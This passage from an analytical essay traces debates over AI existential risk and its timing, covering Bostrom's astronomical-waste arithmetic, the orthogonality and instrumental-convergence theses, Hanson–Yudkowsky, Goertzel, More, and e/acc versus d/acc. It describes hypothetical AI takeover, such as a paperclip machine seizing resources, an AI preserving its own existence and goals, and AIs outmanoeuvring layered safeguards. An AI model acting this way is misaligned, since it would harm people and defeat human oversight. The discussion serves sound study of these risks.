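- **Crunches:** humanity survives but never gets past the human stage.
- **Shrieks:** something beyond humanity arises, but it is a poor and narrow version of what was possible.
- **Whimpers:** civilization advances and gradually loses everything people value. Hanson's race for the stars is one example.

Bostrom listed eleven bangs, roughly from most to least probable. The first four were the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living, and badly programmed superintelligence. In his example of the fourth, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. Flawed superintelligence also appears among the shrieks. He thought it would be misguided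 to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25%, but called this a subjective opinion.

Nobody can learn from extinction by trial and error, so Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called "Maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He wanted "differential technological development", in which people delay dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them, and did not think it necessary to slow technology in general. He included superintelligence among the technologies to speed up because it could help with the other dangers. As a last resort, he would have accepted a pre-emptive attack on a country that refused to regulate nanotechnology, two decades before Yudkowsky wrote about airstrikes on data centres.

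### The arithmetic of *Astronomical Waste*

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from what looks like an extreme case for haste. Stars give off energy that nobody uses, and an advanced civilization could support people with it. Each year that humanity delays settling space therefore means that an enormous number of lives that might have been worth living are never lived.

To estimate that number, he took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that it has 10¹³ stars, that future engineers could get 10⁴² operations a second from each, and that simulating one human mind takes 10¹⁷:

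10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at a time

If each mind lives for a century, 10³⁸ lives are lost for every century of delay. Bostrom converted this to about 10²⁹ lives a second, but a century has roughly 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds, so the figure should be about 3 × 10²⁸. For readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person, he also assumed 10¹⁰ biological humans around each star. This gives 10²³ people at a time, or about 3 × 10¹³ lives a second, which agrees with his "over 10¹³".

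Settlers would need tens of millions of years to fill the supercluster, even at close to the speed of light. This does not affect the estimate much, because a late start delays every later step by the same amount. The assumptions about value matter more. The lives have to be worth living, creating a good life has to count as a benefit, and a life in the distant future has to count as much as one today. Bostrom thought many non-utilitarians could accept something close to these assumptions.

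On these assumptions, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. But delay only shortens the future, while extinction removes all of it. Let *T* be the number of years for which space stays usable, *p* the chance that humanity survives to use them, and *d* a delay that raises this chance by Δ. The delay is worth it if:

(*p* + Δ)(*T* − *d*) > *pT*

which means that *d* must be less than *T*Δ/(*p* + Δ).

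Suppose *T* is a billion years and Δ is one percentage point. A delay of up to 10 million years is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival from 99% to 100%, and a delay of up to nearly 20 million years is worthwhile if it raises the chance from 50% to 51%. Bostrom's figure of "over 10 million years" is therefore right, and it is conservative because he expected galaxies to last for billions of years.

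The number of lives cancels out of the formula, so a sceptic who thought Bostrom's estimate a trillion times too high would still have to accept the same trade between delay and survival. The result depends much more on treating all years as equal. If people discount the future by 3% a year, as economists often do, the entire future is worth about as much as the next 33 years would be without discounting, and a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival is worth only about four months of delay. The argument fails at ordinary rates like this. Bostrom wrote that his view of the waste could tolerate "some degree" of discounting, and at a rate of one in a million a year, a percentage point would still be worth 10,000 years of delay.

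Under the formula, a delay is also useful only if it makes humanity safer. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, waiting ten years carries about a 1% risk of extinction from those dangers alone. Yudkowsky was in a hurry in 1998 because he thought waiting would make things worse, and Bostrom's arithmetic cannot show that he was wrong.

### Paperclips and the case for going first

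In the same year, Bostrom recommended building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He gave his reasons in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). He argued that people would probably develop superintelligence eventually, so they would have to face its dangers at some point, and that a good superintelligence could protect them from nanotechnology.

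Suppose nanotechnology has a 20% chance of causing extinction and superintelligence a 30% chance. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, humanity has a 70% chance of surviving. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the chance is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. Waiting is better only if the extra time brings the risk from superintelligence below 12.5%. This is Yudkowsky's 1999 argument for building superintelligence before nanotechnology, with the added possibility of a bad Singularity.

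The paper also continues their argument about morality. Bostrom still thought that a superintelligence could understand ethics very well and yet want whatever its designers had made it want. If they gave it a goal as arbitrary as making paperclips, it would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

Yudkowsky had worried in 1999 that an AI might discard a built-in goal that it had no reasons for. Bostrom answered, as Yudkowsky had by 2001, that a machine has reason to defend the goals it starts with, so a friendly one would refuse to become unfriendly. This argument works for a machine with one clearly identified top goal. Bostrom admitted that people may not have such a goal. Today's AI models may not either, because developers train them rather than writing a goal into them.

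He also suggested asking the machine how people would judge an outcome if they were more intelligent and had a very long time to think. Yudkowsky built his 2004 proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, around a similar question.

### Two theses about goals

In 1998 Bostrom pointed to clever people who were wicked. By 2012, in *The Superintelligent Will*, he had an argument that did not depend on human examples. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a later defence of the same position, suggests "efficiency" as a better word. A machine can use this skill to count grains of sand as well as to cure diseases. Bostrom therefore concluded that greater intelligence does not commit a mind to any particular final goal, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis.

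Bostrom's thesis is compatible with the existence of moral truths, and even with the claim that everyone who fully understands them will want to obey them. A machine might plan brilliantly but lack the ability to fully understand them, or it might have other desires strong enough to override the desire to obey them. This counters the young Yudkowsky's hope that a superintelligence would discover the right goal and adopt it, unless he could show that skill at planning always brings moral understanding.

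However, the thesis is about which minds are possible, and by itself it gives no reason to expect a dangerous one. Bostrom added that a machine that only wanted to calculate the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. That is plausible if programmers have to write out the goal, but less clear for models that learn from human writing, because nobody knows how to give them exactly one simple goal either.

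He used a second thesis, instrumental convergence, to explain why a machine with a harmless-sounding goal could still be dangerous. Some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal:

- continuing to exist
- keeping the same final goal
- becoming more intelligent
- developing better technology
- acquiring more resources

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had published much of this idea in 2008. Bostrom gave the example of a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can always use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. If it has nothing else to do and can use the resources without any drawback, it never has a reason to stop. Even a machine whose goal concerned only one small region of space could use the rest of the universe for computers and defences. If it sent out probes that copy themselves, it would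 have to supply resources only for the first launch.

This result undermines an assumption in *Astronomical Waste*, which equated safety with the probability that someone eventually colonizes space. If Bostrom was right in 2012, a machine that had killed everyone would probably colonize space too, and do it efficiently, so expansion alone would not show that things had gone well. The Extropians had hoped for expansion because they imagined people, or at least their descendants, enjoying the results.

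The second thesis has limits, some of which Bostrom stated. It applies most clearly to a machine with far-reaching goals and no serious rivals. A machine that needs others to trust it may have reason to change its own goals, and one surrounded by equals may lose more than it gains by trying to conquer them. A program that answers a question and then stops, with no plans for later, has little reason to pursue any of the five aims.

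### What people alive now would lose

Many people think it is good to make people happy but not good in itself to create additional happy people. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view. On this view, extinction is bad for those who die, but the 10³⁸ people who would never exist lose nothing.

Bostrom raised this objection himself in 2003. Sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He thought this would be a huge disaster, but one of roughly the same order as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would not automatically come before everything else. He also thought nobody could confidently put the chance below 1% that some people alive in 2003 would survive until the settlement of space and share in the benefits, perhaps for billions of years. Those people have a strong reason to want faster progress, since they may otherwise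 die of old age first. He had made a similar point in *Existential Risks*, where he wrote that if a good future has to include most of the people now alive, then even a perfectly smooth transition eighty years away counts as an existential disaster.

The two views justify very different lengths of delay. *Astronomical Waste* holds that raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. For people now alive, the same increase is worth a delay of about 16 months if the technology would end all death, because about 0.75% of them die each year.

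Each view has consequences that are hard to accept. If possible people count fully, raising the chance of survival by one in a billion can justify delaying the technology by a year, even if it would have saved 60 million people who die in that year. If possible people don't count at all, it is hard to explain what is wrong with policies that harm people centuries from now. As Bostrom noted, almost anything people do today changes who will later be born, so those future victims would not have existed under a different policy.

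For the next decade he mainly developed the case for caution. *Existential risk prevention as global priority* (Bostrom, 2013) restates Maxipok, and his book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. In an article from that year, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he wrote that human-level AI was very likely if progress continued, but that its date was hard to predict. According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, writers now usually use that phrase from his 2003 paper for the loss of the future through extinction, although Bostrom coined it for the loss caused by delay.

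### *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*

In February 2026, Bostrom returned to the other half of his argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers only people who already exist (Bostrom, 2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since 170,000 people die every day.

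His first model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. The average person has about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching then gives people more expected years of life if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The inequality holds for any *x* below about 97%.

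That number applies only if waiting is not an option. A patient might accept a 90% risk of dying in surgery if the alternative was certain death, but still postpone the operation for a year if a much better surgeon would be available by then. When Bostrom allows for waiting, he finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most. Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety research makes steady but fairly slow progress, since a short wait is enough if research is fast and waiting achieves little if it is very slow.

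These delays are too short because Bostrom assumes a constant death rate. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year. With eight billion people, that would be 200 million deaths a year, but his own figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million, or roughly 0.75% of the population. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so the early years of a delay would bring far fewer deaths than his model implies.

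The difference is large, as the table below shows for a launch assumed to start with a 20% risk of killing everyone, where research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first two rows use Bostrom's formula, and the last two apply the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste* to the same case.

| Who counts, and what waiting costs | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now, with 2.5% dying each year | 8 months | 19% |
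| People alive now, with 0.75% dying each year | 11 years | 6% |
| All future people, with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 29 years | 0.9% |
| All future people, with no other dangers and a billion usable years | 160 years | 1 in 100 million |

Even in the last row, the best delay is far shorter than 10 million years. That figure is the longest delay that removing one percentage point of risk could justify, and research would have no percentage points left to remove long before then. The last row is only an illustration, because no research programme would keep reducing the risk by a tenth every year for 160 years.

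*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) had already found that a sensible risk for humanity as a whole could easily be a few percent. Selfish people would accept more. Binder therefore worried that better safety techniques might tempt them to launch AGI earlier, and so might not always reduce the danger.

In his later, more realistic models, Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a sufficiently capable system, because they can then study it and use it to help with the research. He expects the easy discoveries to run out after a year or so. He therefore favours moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In several of his scenarios, developers should even build the system faster than they would by default.

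He also points out that the best launch date differs from person to person. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving their interests extra weight favours an earlier launch. A treatment for ageing that did not need superintelligence would favour a later launch, since people could then wait longer for better safety. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including secret projects, military control and a temporary ban that never ends. He thinks a leading company could avoid most of these problems by using up its head start on precautions, though he notes that current leads are only a few months.

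Bostrom therefore accepts much of the case for speed. He thinks that accepting a high risk of extinction can be right for the people now alive, and that a permanent ban would be a disaster. The AI company founder Jack Clark, in *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), summarized the paper's argument as being that superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it". The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the paper an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

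Bostrom did not retract his earlier argument, though. The new paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves out future generations, whose interests had been his main reason for caution in 2003, and he says that it does not by itself support any particular policy. In what appears to be his reply in the paper's comments on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view "is the correct stance". He had also planned to work out the best timing for future generations, but wrote in his foreword to the paper's online version that he had set this aside for later work, "which might never get done".

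## Futurists who kept the case for speed

Most of the people who argued with Yudkowsky and Bostrom in the 1990s never came to see AI as the main danger. Max More, Robin Hanson, Ben Goertzel and Ray Kurzweil shared much of their background and knew Yudkowsky's argument well, but each rejected it for a different reason.

### Max More: caution has victims too

At the Extropy Institute's Vital Progress Summit in 2004, More and others criticized the precautionary principle, which many environmental treaties had adopted. In its strong form, the principle requires precautions against any activity that threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has established cause and effect. Whoever wants to go ahead has to prove that the activity is safe. More's *The Proactionary Principle* instead put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology. They would have to show that the harm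 is both likely and severe, and count what everyone would lose without the technology. More wrote that if earlier generations had followed the precautionary principle, there would have been no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

In November 2005, More posted a version to the list that expanded his seven rules to ten. *The Proactionary Principle* (More, 2005) added disinterested experts, people appointed to argue the other side, and a fixed date for reviewing each decision.

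Both versions rank threats by criteria that conflict in the case of AI. More gave priority to known threats over hypothetical ones, immediate over distant ones, and more certain over less certain ones. Human extinction by AI comes last on all three counts. But he also put irreversible harms ahead of temporary ones, and extinction is completely irreversible. Favouring the more certain threat often would not lead to the measure with the highest expected value, although he thought it would. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is far worse than the certain loss of one million.

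The burden of proof matters most when nobody can prove either safety or danger. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) compares the precautionary principle and More's proactionary principle as guides for officials who have to decide while some residents want to go ahead and others want to know more about possible harm to their water. Nobody can yet prove that superintelligence is safe or that it is dangerous, so More's principle allows it and the precautionary principle forbids it.

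In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems. Max More called this "a terrible idea", according to *AI Apocalypse* (Cannon, 2023). More argued that China and Russia would ignore a pause, that medical research would suffer, and that faster chips would accumulate during the pause, so AI would leap ahead when it ended. The last point is a good objection to pausing training alone, but it has less force against a treaty that also limits chips, which Yudkowsky now wants.

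More did not oppose every restriction. He was against connecting powerful AI to dangerous systems, and he preferred special-purpose AI to general AI.

He also expected comparative advantage to give superintelligent machines a reason to cooperate with people. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by hiring him, because it frees her for legal work. But the theory doesn't guarantee that the weaker side will earn enough to live on, or that the stronger side will trade when it could take what it wants. Horses still had a comparative advantage at some jobs after the tractor arrived, but fewer of those jobs were worth the cost of their feed. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

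Later in 2023, More borrowed a list from the writer Rohit Krishnan of eight conditions AI would have to meet to destroy humanity, including being truly intelligent, able to act in the world, uncontrollable and deceptive. If each condition has a 50% chance, the chance of all eight is 0.4%. The British futurist David Wood objected that there are many separate routes to disaster, so the probabilities should be added (Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*). Ten unrelated routes with a 2% chance each would give a combined chance of about 18%.

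More replied in the comments that he too had been uneasy about multiplying the probabilities and had listed obstacles to disaster instead. He accepted Wood's method for AI risks in general, but not for the scenario in which a superintelligence kills everyone. Even for that scenario, the result depends on probabilities that nobody has measured. Eight conditions at 90% each, for example, give 43%. The conditions also tend to occur together, because an AI that can improve itself is harder to control.

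Max More wanted courts, insurers and product recalls to restrain AI companies. He distrusted a central agency because companies tend to capture their regulators and officials have reasons to say no, citing American nuclear regulation as an example. Wood answered that people can learn from local harm but not from worldwide ruin. Liability has the same limit, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth, however many people it puts at risk, and nobody could sue it after an extinction.

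Max More has since become less hopeful about the near future. In *A conversation with Max More*, Prisco reports that More doubts language models will lead to superintelligence or soon cure ageing, and that he expects regulation and culture to slow the adoption of new technology. This weakens his case against a pause, because fewer people would die as a result of a delay if the cure isn't close. He could answer that the danger from AI is then further off too. Wood thinks the deaths from ageing, about 100,000 a day, push people into taking risks with AI. He would rather treat ageing with biotechnology and the kinds of AI that already exist.

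### Robin Hanson: no single AI will race ahead

Hanson expected a bigger economic upheaval than More did. He estimated that the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years in the hunting era, every 900 years in the farming era, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But he thought many firms would share in this growth, as they had in the Industrial Revolution, and that no single AI would suddenly leave the rest of the world behind.

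Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. Hanson began by asking readers to imagine that they were investors looking at a company called UberTool, which had found a set of tools that were useful for improving one another. The company planned to keep the improvements to itself, use them to make still better tools, and reveal itself only when it could dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade anyone that this could work.

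Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. It was many years ahead in the most powerful technology of the century, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even visiting the future to see modern software would have saved it. He argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AI minds would be any different.

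Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not been "recursive" enough. They helped engineers work but did not change the engineers' brains. An AI that improved its own design would change the inventor as well as the tools. He preferred to compare its arrival with that of human intelligence, after which one species took over the planet.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what determines how far a winner pulls ahead. Hanson's list of factors included how easily rivals can copy the winner's work and whether success depends on a few crucial choices or many small ones. After Hanson clarified a point of wording, Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added recursion. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would build on their own successes any more than human teams with good tools do.

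Neither has conceded since. In 2017 Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The DeepMind program learned Go without any human games and, after three days, was stronger than the version that had beaten a world champion. Hanson replied that success at a single game was little evidence about general intelligence. By 2021 Yudkowsky thought events had gone even further against Hanson's view than he himself had predicted. In 2023 Hanson still considered a sudden takeover by one AI very unlikely.

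Hanson and Yudkowsky have each been partly right. Several companies now have models of similar ability, with leads of only a few months, as Hanson expected. But the models got their abilities from one general method of learning, applied on an enormous scale, rather than from thousands of separately built tools, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. The sudden leap he predicted hasn't happened, though he never claimed it would come before AIs could do most of their own research.

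Even if Hanson is right about competition, people may not be safe. Several AIs could bargain with one another and leave humans out, much as colonial powers divided up land that other people lived on. The computer scientist Mark Miller worries more about a single dominant AI. In a conversation with Yudkowsky that the Lifeboat Foundation describes, he argued that a treaty against superintelligence would make that outcome more likely. This could happen if one party cheated while everyone else obeyed, so the argument depends on how well inspectors could detect cheating.

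### Ben Goertzel: nobody had shown that doom was likely

In 2008 the Singularity Institute helped fund OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of human intellectual tasks. Goertzel was the Institute's director of research for a time and shared many of its beliefs. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) began *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* by agreeing that involuntary death is bad, that technology can prevent it, and that humanity is on a risky course.

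In 2010 readers of Goertzel's blog told him that building an AGI without a proof of its safety was much the same as killing everyone. He responded with Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. By the "Scary Idea" he meant the claim that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without such a proof will very probably end the human race. He wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument for this, so he put one together himself:

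1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could soon drift away from them.
3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, it will probably improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it.
4. Unless someone has proved its design friendly, the result will probably have no respect for people's right to exist.

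Goertzel agreed that the conclusion follows from these premises. He found the first fairly plausible but rejected the second, because human values have changed throughout history and have survived. On the third, he thought runaway improvement was possible, but only after an AGI had obviously reached the level of a very intelligent person. He had no strong opinion about the fourth. Showing that something scary is possible, he wrote, is "a very different thing from having an argument that it's likely".

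This is a good objection to near-certainty, and Goertzel was largely right that in 2010 nobody had published the full argument in one place. Bostrom did so at book length in 2014, and Yudkowsky and Soares did in 2025. But Goertzel's uncertainty does not support going ahead. Someone who can't tell whether the risk is 1% or 50% has a strong reason to find out first. And human values have survived so far in creatures with nearly identical brains, which is weak evidence about whether they would survive in a machine.

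Goertzel wanted researchers to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study how they behaved, and develop a theory of machine ethics from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to protect people from other technologies. Companies have since carried out a version of the first half of this plan by selling early systems and studying their behaviour closely. Nobody has organized the joint decision, and the companies are still building. The plan also depends on the assumption that weak systems reveal how strong ones will act, which Yudkowsky had disputed in 2003 with his example of the mannequins.

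Goertzel doubted that anyone could ever prove an AGI safe, because nobody can define "friendly" precisely and practical intelligence seems to need some unpredictability. He told the reader who had compared him to the perpetrators of the Holocaust that people who hold back beneficial AGI over speculative fears are "killing my grandma".

In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel attacks the first premise more strongly than he did in 2010. He argues that nobody will pick a mind at random, and that people will instead raise "mind children" that start with some version of human values and with the purpose of serving someone. This rebuts the premise as he stated it, but Yudkowsky's present case depends only on developers being unable to tell which goals their training has produced, not on a mind being picked at random.

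Goertzel also argues that intelligence and kindness tend to go together, since mammals are more intelligent and warmer than reptiles, and humans care about more species than other mammals do. Yet humans kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. Compassion in mammals may come from caring for their young and living in groups, and an AI would not have had to do either.

Goertzel wants thousands or millions of people to build and govern AGI together, so that no narrow group sets its goals. That would be safer if the main danger is a bad owner. But if an AGI could help a small group kill millions, letting everyone have one would be more dangerous, as Yudkowsky said of nanotechnology in 1997.

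He also recalls that Yudkowsky visited his company in 2000 to persuade him to stop, or at least to think hard about safety, and while there showed off Flare, his new programming language for AI. If his memory is right, Yudkowsky was urging others to be cautious while his own institute still aimed to speed up AI.

### Ray Kurzweil: people will become the machines

Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI, so he thinks that asking what AI will do to people wrongly assumes the two will stay separate. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045, and he repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). During the 2030s, he expects tiny robots in the bloodstream to connect people's brains to remote computers, so that most of a person's thinking happens outside the skull.

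These dates cause a problem for his answer. If human-level AI arrives in 2029 and the connection to the brain comes some years later, people will live alongside AI for those years without having merged with it. If AI improves itself quickly in that time, merging will come too late to protect anyone. Merging also might not protect people when it does come, because if a machine does 99.9% of someone's thinking, that machine's goals matter a great deal.

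Kurzweil's prediction about AI has held up much better than his prediction about molecular robots. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a sceptical response to Kurzweil's 2005 book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson treated both superintelligent AI and molecular robots as things that might exist in a century. Human-level AI by 2029 no longer seems far-fetched, given how much research AI agents already do, but nobody has built robots like the ones needed for Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines.

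### The reunion of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Humanity+, the former World Transhumanist Association, held an online discussion between More, Yudkowsky, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. Kurzweil opened the event, and the four then talked for about an hour without a moderator. The two fullest accounts are Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer puts himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp", and Stellar Moments' unsigned summary, *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026).

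Yudkowsky argued that any superintelligence built as a "black box", whose makers can't see how it works, would kill everyone. When More asked whether this applied only to language models, Yudkowsky said it applied to anything built that way. He had also become less hopeful about transparent designs after seeing how carelessly people had handled the opaque ones.

More replied that everyone is already dying of old age and that AGI might prevent it. He thought only a worldwide authoritarian government could stop AI, and that such a government would itself be an existential danger. He also asked why many AIs, with different training and under different pressures, would all turn against people. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, will treat you much as an AI with one goal would. Bill Gates wants many different things, he said, but he won't give you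 a billion dollars. On this view, the AIs could endanger people without agreeing on anything, as long as none of them had a reason to leave people the resources they need.

More also said that language models were running out of good training data and had not done anything truly new. The second claim no longer holds, because AI models later proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

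Sandberg took a position between them. He thought nobody could prove an AI safe, but that several imperfect safeguards might be enough together, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. If three independent safeguards each stop 90% of failures, one failure in 1,000 gets through all three. But over 1,000 attempts there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through, and an intelligent opponent would look for places where the holes do line up. Sandberg admitted that the safeguards would fail eventually. In the near term, he was more worried about people using language models to make biological weapons.

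Vita-More wanted what she called "bilateral alignment", in which people also give some weight to the machines' preferences. She argued that if you take all the gains from a deal, nobody will want to trade with you again. That is sensible advice for parties who need each other, but a superintelligence might not need people. Her Human+ AI Project objects that Yudkowsky's metaphors "collapse possibility into inevitability", as Goertzel did in 2010.

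Vita-More asked Yudkowsky how he would deal with countries that broke an agreement, and Yudkowsky described the United States and China bombing North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons. Sandberg did not find this absurd, because dull treaty documents strongly influence what governments do. He thought monitoring would be harder, as AI needs less and less equipment.

They agreed most about improving human minds. Yudkowsky had "some hope" for this, because many people start out friendly and others can check whether they stay friendly as they become more intelligent. He also liked uploading, which Sandberg has long favoured. A hundred very paranoid uploads could alter one member of the group, watch what happened, and proceed carefully from there. All four had discussed such ideas on the mailing list in the 1990s.

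Yudkowsky said that they differed in their predictions, not their values. That is mostly right, since none of them wants humanity to die out and all would like to live much longer. But More gives personal freedom more weight than Yudkowsky does, and Vita-More is more willing to count the interests of machines, so they might have disagreed about the bombing even if their predictions had been identical.

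### Effective accelerationism

A younger movement also argues for speed, with much less interest in the dangers. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, someone calling himself Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, on Twitter in May 2022. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible, many of whose members worry about AI. In December 2023, *Forbes* revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and founded the chip company Extropic.

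Verdon and a co-author who used the name Bayeslord based e/acc on thermodynamics. Roughly, they argued in notes from 2022 that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to organize itself in ways that capture more energy and give it off as heat. Life does this, civilizations do it on a larger scale, and intelligence helps them find more energy to use. They concluded that the universe favours the growth of intelligence, and that people should help it along by letting markets and technology develop freely.

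The first step draws on work by the physicist Jeremy England, whose theory applies under particular conditions and remains disputed. Even if the theory were true everywhere, the last step would not follow, because something isn't good just because it tends to happen. Energy use is also a poor measure of what people value. A wood fire gives off about 3,000 times as much heat per kilogram as a human body. Verdon could answer that an intelligent civilization will capture far more energy than a fire in the long run, but so would Bostrom's paperclip machine, which would use the energy of whole galaxies for nothing worthwhile.

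More's group also took its name from thermodynamics, but they used "extropy" only as a symbol, and their principles were about people living longer and better lives. Verdon and Bayeslord moved further from human concerns, professing "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life" in a passage that Memia quotes. Their position is close to Moravec's and the young Yudkowsky's, and to that of Land, from whom e/acc took the idea of "technocapital".

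Marc Andreessen, who helped write the first widely used web browser and now runs a large investment firm, published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. He lists Verdon and Bayeslord among his "patron saints", along with Land, Kurzweil, Engelbart, Hayek and Julian Simon. Andreessen credits Land with the phrase "techno-capital machine" but insists that it works for people, whereas Land expected it to dissolve them. The table compares both versions with the 1990s arguments.

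| Premise | Extropians in the 1990s | Verdon and Bayeslord | Andreessen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why progress should speed up | People will live longer and better | The universe favours the growth of intelligence | People will be richer and freer |
| Limits to growth | Prices and space settlement can overcome them | Civilization should keep capturing more energy | Markets and technology can overcome them |
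| Cost of delay | Patients die waiting for new drugs | Civilization grows more slowly | Deaths that AI could have prevented are "a form of murder" |
| Central control | It slows discovery | It slows discovery and concentrates power | It slows discovery |
| Who inherits the future | People who have improved themselves | Minds of any kind | People, with machines as their tools |
| Risk of extinction | Members argued about it for years | Control over AI is the greater danger | "Existential risk" is one of the enemy's ideas |

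Andreessen's claim about murder repeats the old argument about drug approval, but counts only the people whom caution kills. Gieringer had at least tried to count the people it saves as well. The Extropians had also argued about nanotechnology, uploading and superintelligence with people who thought these technologies might kill everyone. Andreessen treats that worry mainly as a sign of bad faith or low morale.

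Money is the other big difference. More and Bell photocopied their first issue and gave it away, while Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies and Verdon sells hardware for AI. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describes e/acc and effective altruism as a thin philosophical cover for what the technology industry wanted to do anyway. A financial interest doesn't make an argument false, and many people who warn about AI also work for companies that build it. But it is a good reason to check whether the argument omits any downsides, and the manifesto omits the largest one.

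Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* puts the two movements "about an inch apart" on a map of ideologies, because both hope that intelligence will spread through the universe. That fairly describes their hopes for the distant future, but it leaves out their disagreement about whether companies should build superintelligence now, which matters more to anyone alive today.

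### Buterin's d/acc and the movement in 2026

E/acc delighted at least one old Extropian. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* compares it to the writer's first encounter with extropy in the 1990s. The writer also liked Verdon's view of e/acc as a framework that others could "fork", as programmers copy software and take it in a new direction.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had already made such a fork. In his essay "My techno-optimism" (November 2023), he agreed that technology has mostly been good and that delaying it does great harm. He thought AI was different because a superintelligence could replace humans as the most powerful species on Earth, and he put the chance of extinction from AI at about 10%. He proposed "d/acc", which meant speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as vaccines,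 clean indoor air and secure software. The "d" stands mainly for "defensive", but also for "decentralized" and "democratic". In a follow-up in January 2025, he suggested making AI companies and users liable for harm. If that was not enough, he wanted chips designed so that governments could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency.

Much of this resembles the "active shields" that Drexler proposed in 1986 and Bostrom's call in 2002 to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. It also depends on whether defence would beat attack, which Sandberg and Yudkowsky could not agree on when the list discussed it in 1997. Vaccines clearly help the defender, but a general AI that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. No amount of clean air or secure software would protect much against a superintelligence that could invent new ways around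 them. Buterin's emergency brake answers that danger better than his defensive technologies do, but it would need the kind of international control that most accelerationists reject.

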